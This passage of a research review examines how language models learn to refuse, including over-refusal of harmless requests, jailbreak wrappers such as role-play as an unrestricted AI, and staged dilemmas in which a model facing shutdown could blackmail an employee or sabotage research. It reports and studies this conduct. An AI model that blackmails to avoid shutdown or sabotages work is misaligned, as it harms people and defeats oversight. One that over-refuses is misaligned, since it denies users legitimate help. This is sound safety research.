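Xue and colleagues had removed the harm from their training requests to study refusal triggers. They then used 248 of the resulting harmless requests, paired with helpful answers, as training data and compared them with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca. In both cases, they used SFT to teach the uncensored Llama 3 model the same refusals.

The model trained with the matched requests refused 0.99% of school maths problems, while the one trained with Alpaca refused 95.75%. On OR-Bench's hard subset, their refusal rates were 59.21% and 99.85%. The matched requests led to a higher attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, 7.95% compared with 1.36% for Alpaca, though both are far below the 85.71% before safety training.

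All of these rates come from counting refusal phrases, so an answer to a harmful request counts as a successful attack if it has no such phrase, even if it only explains a legal alternative. Training on matched harmless requests could well encourage answers that offer legal alternatives without refusing, so the true loss of safety may be smaller than measured.

The maths result is the most dramatic, but it is weak evidence about triggers. The matched data probably removed a general tendency to refuse, though it's odd that 22,000 helpful answers didn't do the same. Xue and colleagues suggest that in technical work, words like "inject" and "drop" are easy to separate from their dangerous uses. That might explain an improvement on database queries, but hardly one on school maths.

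JailbreakBench gives a better comparison because its harmful requests come with a harmless set in the same format. The table shows the percentage of each set that the models refused and the difference between the two.

| Model and training | Harmless training data | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before training | – | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3, SFT | Alpaca | 100 | 96 | 4 |
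| Llama 3, SFT | Matched | 97 | 56 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5, before training | – | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | Alpaca | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | Matched | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Matched | 95 | 18 | 77 |

SFT with Alpaca made both models refuse nearly everything in either set. With matched requests they became more selective, although they still refused most of the harmless ones. Reinforcement learning with matched requests did much better on this benchmark. But that model refused 57% of OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 17% before any safety training, so it was still reacting to alarming but harmless requests.

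The two harmless datasets differ in size, style and source, so the gains might not come from the matching. Xue and colleagues varied the matching more directly in another SFT experiment. When they replaced the harmless requests with their level 2 rewordings, Llama 3's refusal rate on ordinary user requests rose from 21% to 55%. With the looser level 3 rewordings, it was 60%, about the same as with Alpaca. Close matching therefore seems to matter a great deal, possibly because a model can tell loosely matched requests from harmful ones by their subject, without detecting the harm.

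### The same wrappers for both kinds of request

Wu, Tong and colleagues also used SFT, but matched requests by wrapper instead of by subject. They put 250 harmful requests from the public set AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca into seven kinds of wrapper, including academic research, fiction, a thought experiment and role-play as an AI with no rules. For example, a request for a fake news story designed to cause panic and a question about reducing air pollution both appear as material for the same thriller, so the model can't use the thriller to decide whether to refuse.

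All versions of a request form an intent group, and the right decision is the same for every version. For each wrapped version, the model learns to write out the original request and then repeat the response it gave to that request before training. The dataset has 5,750 examples, including two plain versions of each harmful request.

The researchers developed two training methods from this data. One of them, WIFA-Boost, has two stages of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The first stage uses the whole dataset, and the second uses the same harmful examples but the original, unwrapped versions of the 500 harmless requests.

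The other method, anchored group-consistent refusal training (A-GCRT), adds two terms to the SFT loss and aims to limit over-refusal. Each update uses K = 3 wrapped versions from one intent group. At the start of the response, just after the restated request, the model has a raw score for every possible next token. Its decision score for version i, written s_i, is the highest raw score among tokens that often begin refusals, such as "Sorry", minus the highest among tokens that often begin answers, such as "Sure". A positive s_i therefore means that the model leans towards refusing. If s̄ is the mean of the three decision scores, the added terms are

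consistency = (1/K) Σ (s_i − s̄)²

anchor = max(0, 5 − s̄) for a harmful request, or max(0, 5 + s̄) for a harmless one

and the full loss is

SFT loss + 0.3 × (consistency + anchor)

Suppose three versions of a harmful request have scores of 6, 2 and −2. The mean is 2, so the consistency term is 10.7 and the anchor term is 3. If all three scores were 5, both terms would be zero. The consistency term would also be zero for a model that refused every request with equal confidence. The anchor term prevents this by pushing the average score for harmless requests down to −5 or lower.

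During training, the model's context already contains the correct plain request when the model computes this score. The two added terms therefore train the model to decide about a request whose wrapper has already been removed. The model has to learn to remove the wrapper through the ordinary SFT loss.

The next table gives the average attack success rate over 15 kinds of attack that weren't among the training wrappers.

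| Model | Before training | A-GCRT | WIFA-Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 16.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.5% | 17.5% | 17.4% |

Some of these attacks closely resemble the training wrappers, because they also ask the model to play an unrestricted AI. But A-GCRT also helped against less similar attacks. On Qwen, it reduced the success rate of past-tense rewordings from 29.0% to 11.5%. It also reduced the success rate of PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewriting a request until it works, from 55.5% to 26.5%. These reductions could also come from the model becoming more cautious overall, so the results on harmless requests matter too.

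### The Qwen results as a two-by-two test

Wu, Tong and colleagues tested Qwen on SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, both in plain form and reworded in five ways, and on OR-Bench's hard subset of harmless requests that look harmful. If we treat plain, alarming wording as the trigger, these requests fill three of the four cells in the two-by-two test. The missing cell is harmless requests with no trigger. In the last two columns of this table, we assume that the refusal rate for that cell was zero, which is probably close for ordinary requests.

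| Training | Plain harmful (r₁₁) | Reworded harmful (r₁₀) | Harmless lookalike (r₀₁) | Effect of harm | Effect of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 66.4% | 22.1% | 25.7% | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Plain refusal SFT | 81.4% | 36.0% | 78.9% | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| WIFA-Boost | 81.1% | 63.7% | 56.0% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| A-GCRT | 63.4% | 46.7% | 17.4% | 0.46 | 0.17 |

Plain refusal training made Qwen refuse more requests of every kind, but the increase was largest for harmless requests that look harmful. This resembles the invented model B, which refuses because of wording. A-GCRT shifted Qwen the other way, making its refusals depend more on harm than on the trigger. WIFA-Boost also increased the effect of harm but barely changed the effect of the trigger.

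This comparison is rough because the requests from OR-Bench and SORRY-Bench aren't matched. The rewordings also change more than the trigger. They include slang, technical terms, two kinds of persuasion and a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet.

A-GCRT raised Qwen's refusal rate on enciphered requests from 10.2% to 97.3%, which accounts for about 17 of the 25 points it gained on reworded requests. But with GPT-4o as the judge instead of a larger Qwen model, the rate was already 97.7% before training. A small model may produce nonsense when it can't read a cipher, and the judges may have disagreed about whether nonsense is a refusal.

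Without the cipher, plain refusal training led to refusals of 42% of reworded harmful requests, compared with 34% for A-GCRT. A-GCRT's advantage is therefore fewer refusals of harmless requests. With GPT-4o as the judge, over-refusal still fell from 23.2% to 16.6%.

This result didn't hold for every model. A-GCRT raised over-refusal on OR-Bench from 30.9% to 38.9% on Llama and from 16.1% to 28.5% on Mistral. Even on Qwen, the result depended heavily on one setting. Changing the 5 in the anchor term to 7.5 raised over-refusal from 17.4% to 49.4%.

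Sharing wrappers also did not prevent over-refusal. When the researchers trained Qwen on wrapped harmless requests without having it restate the original request, it refused 76.0% of OR-Bench's hard subset, slightly more than the 72.7% it refused after training with unwrapped harmless requests. This makes sense because a shared wrapper can rule out only the wrapper as a reason to refuse. The harmful and harmless requests inside the wrappers are about quite different subjects, so the model can still learn to refuse alarming words. Testing the effect of the wrappers directly would require counting refusals of new harmless requests inside them, but all the harmless benchmarks in the study use plain requests.

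### Preference pairs on harmless requests

In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to harmless requests that models are likely to refuse. They started with existing requests and had GPT-4o add sensitive words, emotional language or misleading context. An automated search kept the versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was most likely to refuse, and GPT-4o checked that they were still harmless. For 3,000 of these requests, GPT-4o wrote a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one.

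The researchers combined this data with TRIDENT-Core, the safety training set that supplied their starting requests, and trained the same Llama model with either SFT or DPO. The harmful and harmless requests therefore have a common source, although they aren't closely matched pairs. The table shows refusal rates, as judged by a GPT model. HarmBench and JailbreakV contain harmful requests, while the XSTest and SGTest requests are harmless.

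| Training | HarmBench | JailbreakV | XSTest | SGTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| SFT on TRIDENT-Core alone | 100% | 81% | 55% | 54% |
| SFT with harmless lookalikes | 96% | 74% | 7% | 9% |
| DPO with harmless lookalikes | 95% | 67% | 5% | 6% |

The DPO model refused more often than the original model on JailbreakV and less often on both harmless benchmarks. This is better than Zbib and colleagues' result in Arabic, where preference pairs that ranked an answer above a refusal moved refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests in the same direction. So preference pairs on harmless requests can make a model more selective about what it refuses.

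DPO's advantage over SFT is less clear. DPO led to slightly less over-refusal but also to fewer refusals of harmful requests, as a small drop in general caution would. The two methods also used different learning rates.

There is a theoretical reason to think that rejecting the refusal explicitly might help. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, investigated why SFT can leave models refusing harmless lookalikes even when the training data includes such requests with helpful answers. For a harmless request i, they define the refusal preference margin as

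m_i = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

This is close to the margin in DPO, without β or the reference model. Let ḡ be the combined gradient of the SFT loss on harmful requests. Let g_i be the gradient for the harmless request with its helpful answer as the target, and g_i′ the gradient with a refusal as the target. A small training step of size η on the harmful requests then changes the margin by approximately

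η ⟨g_i′ − g_i, ḡ⟩

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it more likely to refuse a harmless lookalike. This happens when the changes needed to refuse the harmful requests are more like those for refusing the lookalike than those for answering it. Chen, Hao and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from harmful requests were also similar to one another, so their effects could add up, while those from harmless lookalikes varied more. Each helpful answer may therefore have to counteract the combined effect of many refusals.

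*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spillover during SFT. As three models learned to refuse harmful requests, they also refused more harmless lookalikes. In one model, the estimated influence of the two kinds of request on each other stayed high throughout training.

On a harmless preference pair, DPO trains the model to make the refusal less likely as well as the answer more likely. This might counter the spillover more effectively than SFT does, but neither study tested DPO.

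### Reasons or finer triggers?

A matched pair of requests rules out the features they share as the basis for refusal, but not the ones that differ, and harm is rarely the only difference. In Xue and colleagues' filing cabinet example, a model could fit both versions by learning to refuse requests containing "steal" and answer those containing "legally". That rule would make fewer mistakes than refusing anything about filing cabinets, but it is still a shortcut, and a thief could exploit it by adding "legally" to the request.

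More matched data should make it harder for a model to rely on such shortcuts, especially if the harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways. But if the same model writes every harmless version from the same instructions, they may all share a recognizable style. The 248 matched requests came from GPT-4o, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the extraction process can introduce noise and miss subtle harm.

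Removing one trigger can also leave a model more dependent on another. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used SFT and reinforcement learning to study this in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They identified the words in each harmful request that most affected refusal, then had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing the same words. They also tested whether refusals depended on the chat template, the fixed markers that software places around a user's message.

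In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, adding these harmless requests cut average over-refusal from 74.3% to 28.7%. But removing the chat template then reduced safety by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 6.5 without the harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, the model resisted 98.7% of attacks with the template and only 77.6% without it. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), over-refusal also fell sharply, while the safety loss from removing the template rose only from 12.8 to 14.4 points.

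Liu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from one shortcut to another, but the model may instead have become less cautious, which made its refusals easier to disrupt. In either case, a test of over-refusal alone would have missed the problem. Training the model to give the same response with or without access to the template reduced the loss to 3.6 points and kept average over-refusal at 31.0%.

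They also found that the final model resisted three unrelated kinds of attack better than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This isn't enough to support their conclusion that the model had not moved on to other shortcuts, because resisting attacks doesn't show why a model refuses. The model also still refused 47% of the harmless requests in a benchmark called FalseReject.

New matched requests can help to distinguish reasons from finer triggers if they break the link between the harm and the words that marked it during training. For the filing cabinet, a researcher could test these two requests:

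- **Harmful:** How can I get into a colleague's locked filing cabinet and take her papers? I'm legally employed here.
- **Harmless:** How can I get into my own locked filing cabinet before someone steals the papers in it?

A model that learned to refuse "steal" and accept "legally" would get both wrong, while a model that learned to refuse theft should get both right. The second model should also handle new pairs where the harm depends on something else, such as consent or a person's age. Wu, Li and colleagues tried a simpler change with the original Llama model, which refused to say how to "bomb" a school test but answered when they replaced "bomb" with "fail". Repeating such changes after DPO, and including harmful requests with equally mild wording, would show whether the training had weakened the trigger in general or only in familiar examples.

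*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of matched requests for testing models rather than training them. Each of its 115 tasks has a benign request, a malicious one and an ambiguous one that could serve either purpose, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous request. The researchers tested 20 models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, had about the same average rate of safe responses across individual requests, but GPT-5.4 was more likely to respond safely to all three versions of the same task.

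The paraphrases gave more direct evidence that wording matters. On average, a model responded safely to all five ambiguous versions of 53.2% of tasks and unsafely to all five versions of 21.4%. For the remaining 25.4%, its responses were safe for some wordings and unsafe for others. A safe response can include limited help, so these results don't measure refusal directly.

Some of the changes may also be noise. The automatic grader was least accurate on ambiguous requests, and many of the models ran with their default randomness. Giving each model the same wording five times would show how often its responses change by chance.

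## Training on the explanation given to the user

Matched requests vary what users ask for to help a model identify the harm. Developers can also keep the requests the same and change the responses, so that each refusal explains what is wrong with the request. A model can produce "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" without identifying the harm, but it may have to identify the harm to give the right explanation.

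### Splitting refusals into an apology and a reason

Kim and Kim tested this idea with SFT. They took 256 harmful requests from a public safety dataset in which most refusals open with a stock sentence and continue with a rationale. A larger Llama model put all the responses into that order, then wrote versions with only the stock sentence, only the rationale, or the two parts in a different order. They mixed each version with 1,024 ordinary instructions and used it to train base models, which had no earlier instruction or safety training.

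A rationale-only response gives the reason for refusing without openly declining. If a user asks for ways to make counterfeit money, the model points out that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring severe penalties, and gives no instructions.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied after each kind of training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while the XSTest and OKTest requests are harmless but look harmful.

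| Training response | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock sentence alone | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Rationale, then stock sentence | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Rationale alone | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale alone, in generic terms | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Rationale alone, naming the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
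| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |

Dropping the stock sentence raised compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 39% to 71% and increased harmful compliance only slightly. It also didn't make the model easier to attack. On four other benchmarks, which include disguised requests, the model gave harmful answers 20% of the time on average after training on rationales alone, 21% after training on rationales and the stock sentence, and 25% after training on the stock sentence alone. The study's three other model families also did about as well on these benchmarks with rationales alone as with both.

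But adding a rationale after the stock sentence made over-refusal slightly worse in three of the four models, including Llama. When Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples to 2,048, adding the rationale reduced over-refusal in all four models, though usually by much less than removing the stock sentence did. Llama complied with 16% of XSTest requests after training on the stock sentence alone, 35% with both parts and 70% with the rationale alone. So a model can learn something from a reason that follows a refusal, but it seems to learn far less than from a reason given without one.

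### Why the opening matters

Moving the stock sentence to the end, with the content kept as close as possible to the original, raised Llama's XSTest compliance from 39% to 60%. Removing the sentence altogether raised compliance by 32 points, so the move alone achieved about two-thirds of that gain. In the other three models, it achieved about two-fifths to six-sevenths. A large part of the benefit therefore comes from how the response begins.

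The SFT objective suggests why. Write x for the request, s for the stock sentence and r for the rationale. When the sentence comes first, the log probability of the whole response is

log p(s | x) + log p(r | x, s)

The first term trains the model to start refusing, and the same sentence fits every harmful request. The second trains it to explain a refusal that it has already begun. When the rationale comes first, the log probability is instead

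log p(r | x) + log p(s | x, r)

Now the model has to predict the rationale from the request alone. If the rationale begins "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the model has to connect this particular request with counterfeiting from the first word. (The two terms share the same parameters, so training on a later rationale can still affect how the model starts, as the results with more data suggest.)

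A fixed opening can cause over-refusal even if it contains no refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" at the start of the rationale-only responses, XSTest compliance fell in all four models, from 71% to 44% in Llama. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, the model trained with this opening thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber, while the model trained on rationales alone explained how to use epoxy putty. The opening probably came to have the same effect as an apology, because an explanation of some danger always followed it in the safety data.

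Varying the stock sentence helped less reliably. Replacing the original sentences with 15 different wordings raised XSTest compliance from 39% to 55% in Llama and from 49% to 63% in Mistral, but didn't change it in Gemma. Mistral's compliance with harmful requests also rose, from 1% to 10% on AdvBench and from 0% to 9% on MaliciousInstruct.

Kim and Kim also measured Llama's uncertainty about its first token as entropy, which is 0 when one token is certain. On AdvBench requests, the entropy was 0.04 after training on both parts and 1.11 after training on rationales alone, which is about the uncertainty of a choice between three equally likely tokens. The low entropy alone doesn't show that the model trained on both parts used a trigger, since a model that recognised harm perfectly and had only one way to refuse would be just as certain.

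They then blanked out one token at a time in harmless requests and checked which ones changed the entropy. In the model trained on both parts, the influential tokens were risky-looking in 61% of the 79 XSTest requests they inspected and uninformative in another 30%. In the rationale-only model, they carried the meaning of the request in all but one case. This is better evidence of triggers, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The first token of the response largely determines whether the model trained on both parts refuses, while in the rationale-only model it may only determine how an explanation begins.

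### Reasons, or just more specific responses?

Length doesn't explain the advantage of the rationale-only responses, which were longer than the stock refusal. When Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each rationale, making the responses about as long as a stock refusal, Llama complied with 74% of XSTest requests. The advantage also held for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

It is harder to tell whether the model benefits from the reason itself or from a response that varies with the request. The generic version replaced any mention of the requested act with a phrase such as "this kind of behavior", while the request-specific version named the act. Both were edited under instructions to change as little else as possible, so the gap between 66% and 80% on XSTest comes mainly from naming the act rather than from giving a better reason. It would be useful to test responses that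 name the act and decline without giving a reason, such as "You're asking how to counterfeit money, and I won't help with that." If these worked as well, the explanation would have added little.

The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain because the judge counted any response to a harmless request as a refusal if it included a disclaimer or ethical caution, even if the model went on to answer. In one example, a model was asked how to shoot a goal in football. It apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave shooting tips, and the judge counted this as a refusal. Models trained to apologise are presumably more likely to respond this way. Under a looser rule, the rationale-only version of Llama complied with 81% of XSTest requests instead of 71%, but there is no such figure for the models trained with the stock sentence.

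These experiments didn't use refusal pairs, and adding a rationale to the chosen response might have less effect under DPO. SFT keeps training the model on the rationale until it predicts the words well, but DPO's training signal shrinks once the harmful answer has become very unlikely. The model may then learn little more from the rationale, even if it still predicts the words poorly. None of these studies tested this. One way to do so would be to use each of Kim and Kim's versions as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one.

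### Explaining good conduct in staged dilemmas

Reasons may also matter when no user has asked for anything harmful and the model has to decide how to act. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in staged dilemmas. In one, the model is about to be shut down and could blackmail the employee responsible, who is having an affair. The others offer it chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

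The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and had Claude respond. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well and used them for supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4. They then generated new responses with instructions to be transparent, respect rules and leave final decisions to people, and removed these instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss the model's values and ethics openly. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across the three kinds of test.

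| Additional SFT data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas with good behaviour, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas with good behaviour and more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewrite | 19% |

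Training on examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Training on responses with more ethical reasoning worked much better, and the results were similar when the researchers cut some of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts each. They had turned off the model's extended thinking, so the reasoning was part of the visible response.

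The researchers also tried selecting responses with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning, but this worked less well than filtering out misconduct. They think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at recognizing good conduct in these situations. Preference pairs labelled by that model would probably have contained the same mistakes.

The advice data was very different from the test. The user faces the dilemma, and Claude helps them think it through. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asks whether automated defences should have more freedom to act without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, discusses an earlier blackout that an automated response caused, and suggests ways to speed up decisions while keeping people in charge. Three million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The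 resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

That broader result matters because a model can learn to pass one kind of test and little else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the synthetic dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on the dilemmas. A model has the same problem if it refuses familiar requests but complies when the same harm is requested in a new form.

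### Better reasons or simply better responses?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. The results only partly support this, because the added instructions changed what the model proposed to do as well as how much it explained. They specified values such as honesty and deference to people.

Their published examples show this overlap. In a response written without the extra instructions, Claude still rejects sabotage, saying it would compromise its integrity. With the instructions, it lists more obligations and also plans to raise its objections through proper channels. Both responses give reasons, but the second gives more and describes better conduct.

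The final rewriting step raises the same problem. Another copy of Claude read each piece of advice beside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how its models should think and behave, and rewrote the advice to follow it more closely. Without this step, training reduced misconduct only from 22% to 19%. But the first drafts also gave advice on ethical dilemmas and were written under instructions to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained plenty of reasoning. The rewrite improved either that reasoning or the advice itself, and the experiment can't separate the two. The researchers could separate them by deleting the explanations from the final responses while keeping the recommended actions, much as Kim and Kim separated rationales from refusals.

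Other changes to training also produced broad improvements. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied system prompts and descriptions of unneeded tools to reinforcement learning tasks in which users made harmful requests. Misconduct in the staged dilemmas then fell faster during training, although the users' messages were unchanged. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that training on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits improved behaviour outside the training domains. Good generalisation therefore isn't enough to show that a model learned from explanations.

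Avoiding blackmail also differs from refusing a user's request, because in the staged dilemmas the model has to pass up an opportunity that nobody asked it to take. A model could do this by becoming passive in general, much like refusing every request. The reported misconduct rates can't rule this out, since they cover only cases where the model should hold back. Testing for it would require matched dilemmas in which a drastic step, such as reporting a real fraud to the right person, is correct.

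Most of these experiments used SFT. The researchers report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning, but they give no comparable figures, and they didn't train on refusal pairs.

### Documents that explain the values

Explanations can also appear in documents instead of responses. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories could describe a character's thoughts and motives as well as its actions. After this training and some ordinary SFT on conversations, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

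The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories mattered, and suggest that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked. The model answered differently when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about its own, so it hadn't fully adopted the character in the documents.

A similar experiment by OpenAI had much weaker results. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs making ethical choices. The AIs behaved well in one version of the documents and badly in another. Both versions included the AI's reasons for rejecting the alternative. The researchers then trained the models on reasoning tasks such as maths and coding, without any safety training.

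On multiple-choice questions closely related to the training documents, the model trained on documents about good behaviour did best and the one trained on documents about bad behaviour did worst. In most tests of open-ended conversation, these two models behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. In agentic tests, none of the three was clearly better on average.

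If documents about misconduct help as much as documents about good conduct, the model can't be learning mainly from the reasons for behaving well. OpenAI suggests that both sets may simply have made AI safety more salient to the model. This doesn't refute the Anthropic results, because the documents came from a different source and weren't about a constitution, and the later training also differed. It does show why such experiments should also test documents that cover the same subject but support the wrong values.

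### When the same examples fit two motives

A more direct test is to give models the same examples of behaviour but different explanations for it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, called model spec midtraining. They first train the model on documents about the values it should have, then use SFT on examples of behaviour. If the explanations matter, models should generalise differently from the same examples depending on which documents came first.

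*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of these experiments on six models. The examples showed a preference for cream cheese. One set of documents linked this preference to affordability and another to America. The researchers then measured whether each model had come to favour affordable or American things more generally.

Documents that praise America could make a model more pro-American without changing what it learns from the cheese examples. To separate these effects, write T for the strength of the trait, D for training on the documents and E for training on the examples. The quantity of interest is

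T(D and E) − T(E only) − T(D only) + T(neither)

The interaction is positive when the documents and examples together strengthen the trait by more than the sum of their separate effects. Of the 12 results, from six models and two traits, six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama showed the effect for America (0.16) but not for affordability (−0.04), while Mistral-Nemo showed it for affordability (0.20) but not for America (0.01). So explanations can change what a model learns from the same examples, but they didn't do so consistently, and each result came from a single training run.

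Baines and colleagues found a much larger effect when they re-measured the original study's models on staged dilemmas like Anthropic's. In Qwen2.5-32B, SFT on examples of good conduct, which included written reasoning, reduced misconduct from 67% to 48%. Training on the documents as well reduced it to 3%. The documents added much less in Qwen3-32B, where the misconduct rate was 51% before training, 14% after the examples and 11% with both.

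The benefit was easy to weaken. When the researchers trained their own versions of Qwen2.5, replacing 2% of the good examples with bad ones raised misconduct from 6% to 31% in the model trained on the documents. Misconduct reached 65% in the model trained without them, so the documents still offered some protection. With 20% bad examples, the model trained on the documents returned to the original rate of 67%. Qwen3 was less sensitive and didn't return to its original rate until 80% of the examples were bad.

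The same paper includes an invented task that more closely resembles the problem with refusal pairs. A model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. Both rules pick the same crew in all 8,192 SFT examples, just as the same refusal pairs can fit either a rule of refusing theft or a rule of refusing requests about filing cabinets. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about one rule or the other before fine-tuning it on the examples.

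The documents largely determined which rule the model learned. When the rules later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the one that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. An explanation can resolve an ambiguity in the examples. But after 164 of the examples (2%) were replaced with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

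That change makes sense because those 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished the two rules. Similarly, a single contrasting pair was enough to reverse the trigger's influence in the toy model of DPO. A developer could take advantage of this by adding a few good matched requests. But more than 2% of the pairs in real preference data may well contradict the intended policy, given how often the BeaverTails annotators disagreed.

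Documents did less to teach rules that never appeared in the SFT examples. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time when the documents covered them and 19% when they didn't. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement was smaller still when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. A refusal policy that listed a harm without demonstrating a refusal might have a similarly limited effect, although assigning crews is a very different task from recognising a dangerous request.

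The models could also state the charter without following it. After the 2% change, GLM-4.5-Air still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, even though it now usually chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues also replaced SFT with reinforcement learning in a Gemma model, again using tasks where both rules agreed. Without a reasoning step, documents about the charter raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 under SFT. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

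## Reasoning before the answer, and reasons attached to the pair

A model can give a reason for a refusal, or quote a charter, without having used either to decide. Developers have tried to tie the reason more closely to the decision by putting it outside the message to the user.

One option is a reasoning trace, the working that the model writes before its answer and that the user may never see. For the filing cabinet theft, the model might note in the trace that the documents belong to someone else before declining. Developers can also compare traces separately from answers, so that training favours sound reasoning as well as a safe reply. A third option is to leave the responses unchanged and attach a rationale to the preference pair, such as "The first response is better because the second helps the user to steal."

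### A rationale for the preference

A rationale attached to the pair supplies exactly what refusal pairs leave out. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, proposed a loss for this, rationale-DPO:

L(θ) = −E [ log σ(m) + γ log π_θ(e | x, y_c ≻ y_r) ]

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, where m is the margin between the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r. In the second term, e is the rationale, and y_c ≻ y_r means that y_c was preferred to y_r. The researchers show the model the request and both responses, ask why the chosen one is better, and take the log probability that the model assigns to the rationale. γ sets the rationale's weight. The terms add because the joint probability of a preference and its rationale is the probability of the preference times the probability of the rationale given that preference,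 and a logarithm turns this product into a sum.

The second term is SFT on explanations. It has no σ(−m) factor, so it keeps training the model on the rationale after the DPO term's gradient has shrunk. But explaining a preference is a different task from refusing, because the input includes both responses and the preference label, whereas in normal use it includes only the request. The rationale can affect refusals only because both tasks use the same parameters. A model could in principle learn to explain every pair correctly while still refusing in response to a surface trigger.

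Just and colleagues tested the method on general preferences, not on refusals. They used up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, and had Mistral-7B write the rationales for its own training. GPT-4o judged the results. On Orca, DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to reach a 60% win rate against the SFT model, while Rationale-DPO needed 3,000 and later passed 66%. Rationale-DPO also won over 60% of direct comparisons with DPO on both datasets. Adding rationales to ORPO helped too, with 55% wins against 43% for ordinary ORPO.

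The content of the rationales mattered. When the researchers shuffled them so that each pair had a rationale from another pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the correct ones. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. So the benefit doesn't come merely from training on more text. But these comparisons don't measure how much good rationales help, because training on bad ones is probably worse than training on none.

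The rationales also affected response length. After training on Orca, the DPO model's responses were more than five times as long as those of the rationale-DPO model. Just and colleagues found that responses became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. Explaining a preference can therefore change how a model responds, at least when the explanation is about something as simple as length.

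Harm may be harder to teach this way. General rationales produced faster gains than detailed ones, and Just and colleagues suggest this is because general ones repeat the same few qualities across many pairs. For refusal pairs, the most general rationale would be that one response declines a harmful request. That rationale fits every pair, so it wouldn't help the model tell the theft and the filing cabinet apart. A detailed rationale would name the theft, and in Kim and Kim's SFT experiments, responses that named the requested act caused less over-refusal than generic ones.

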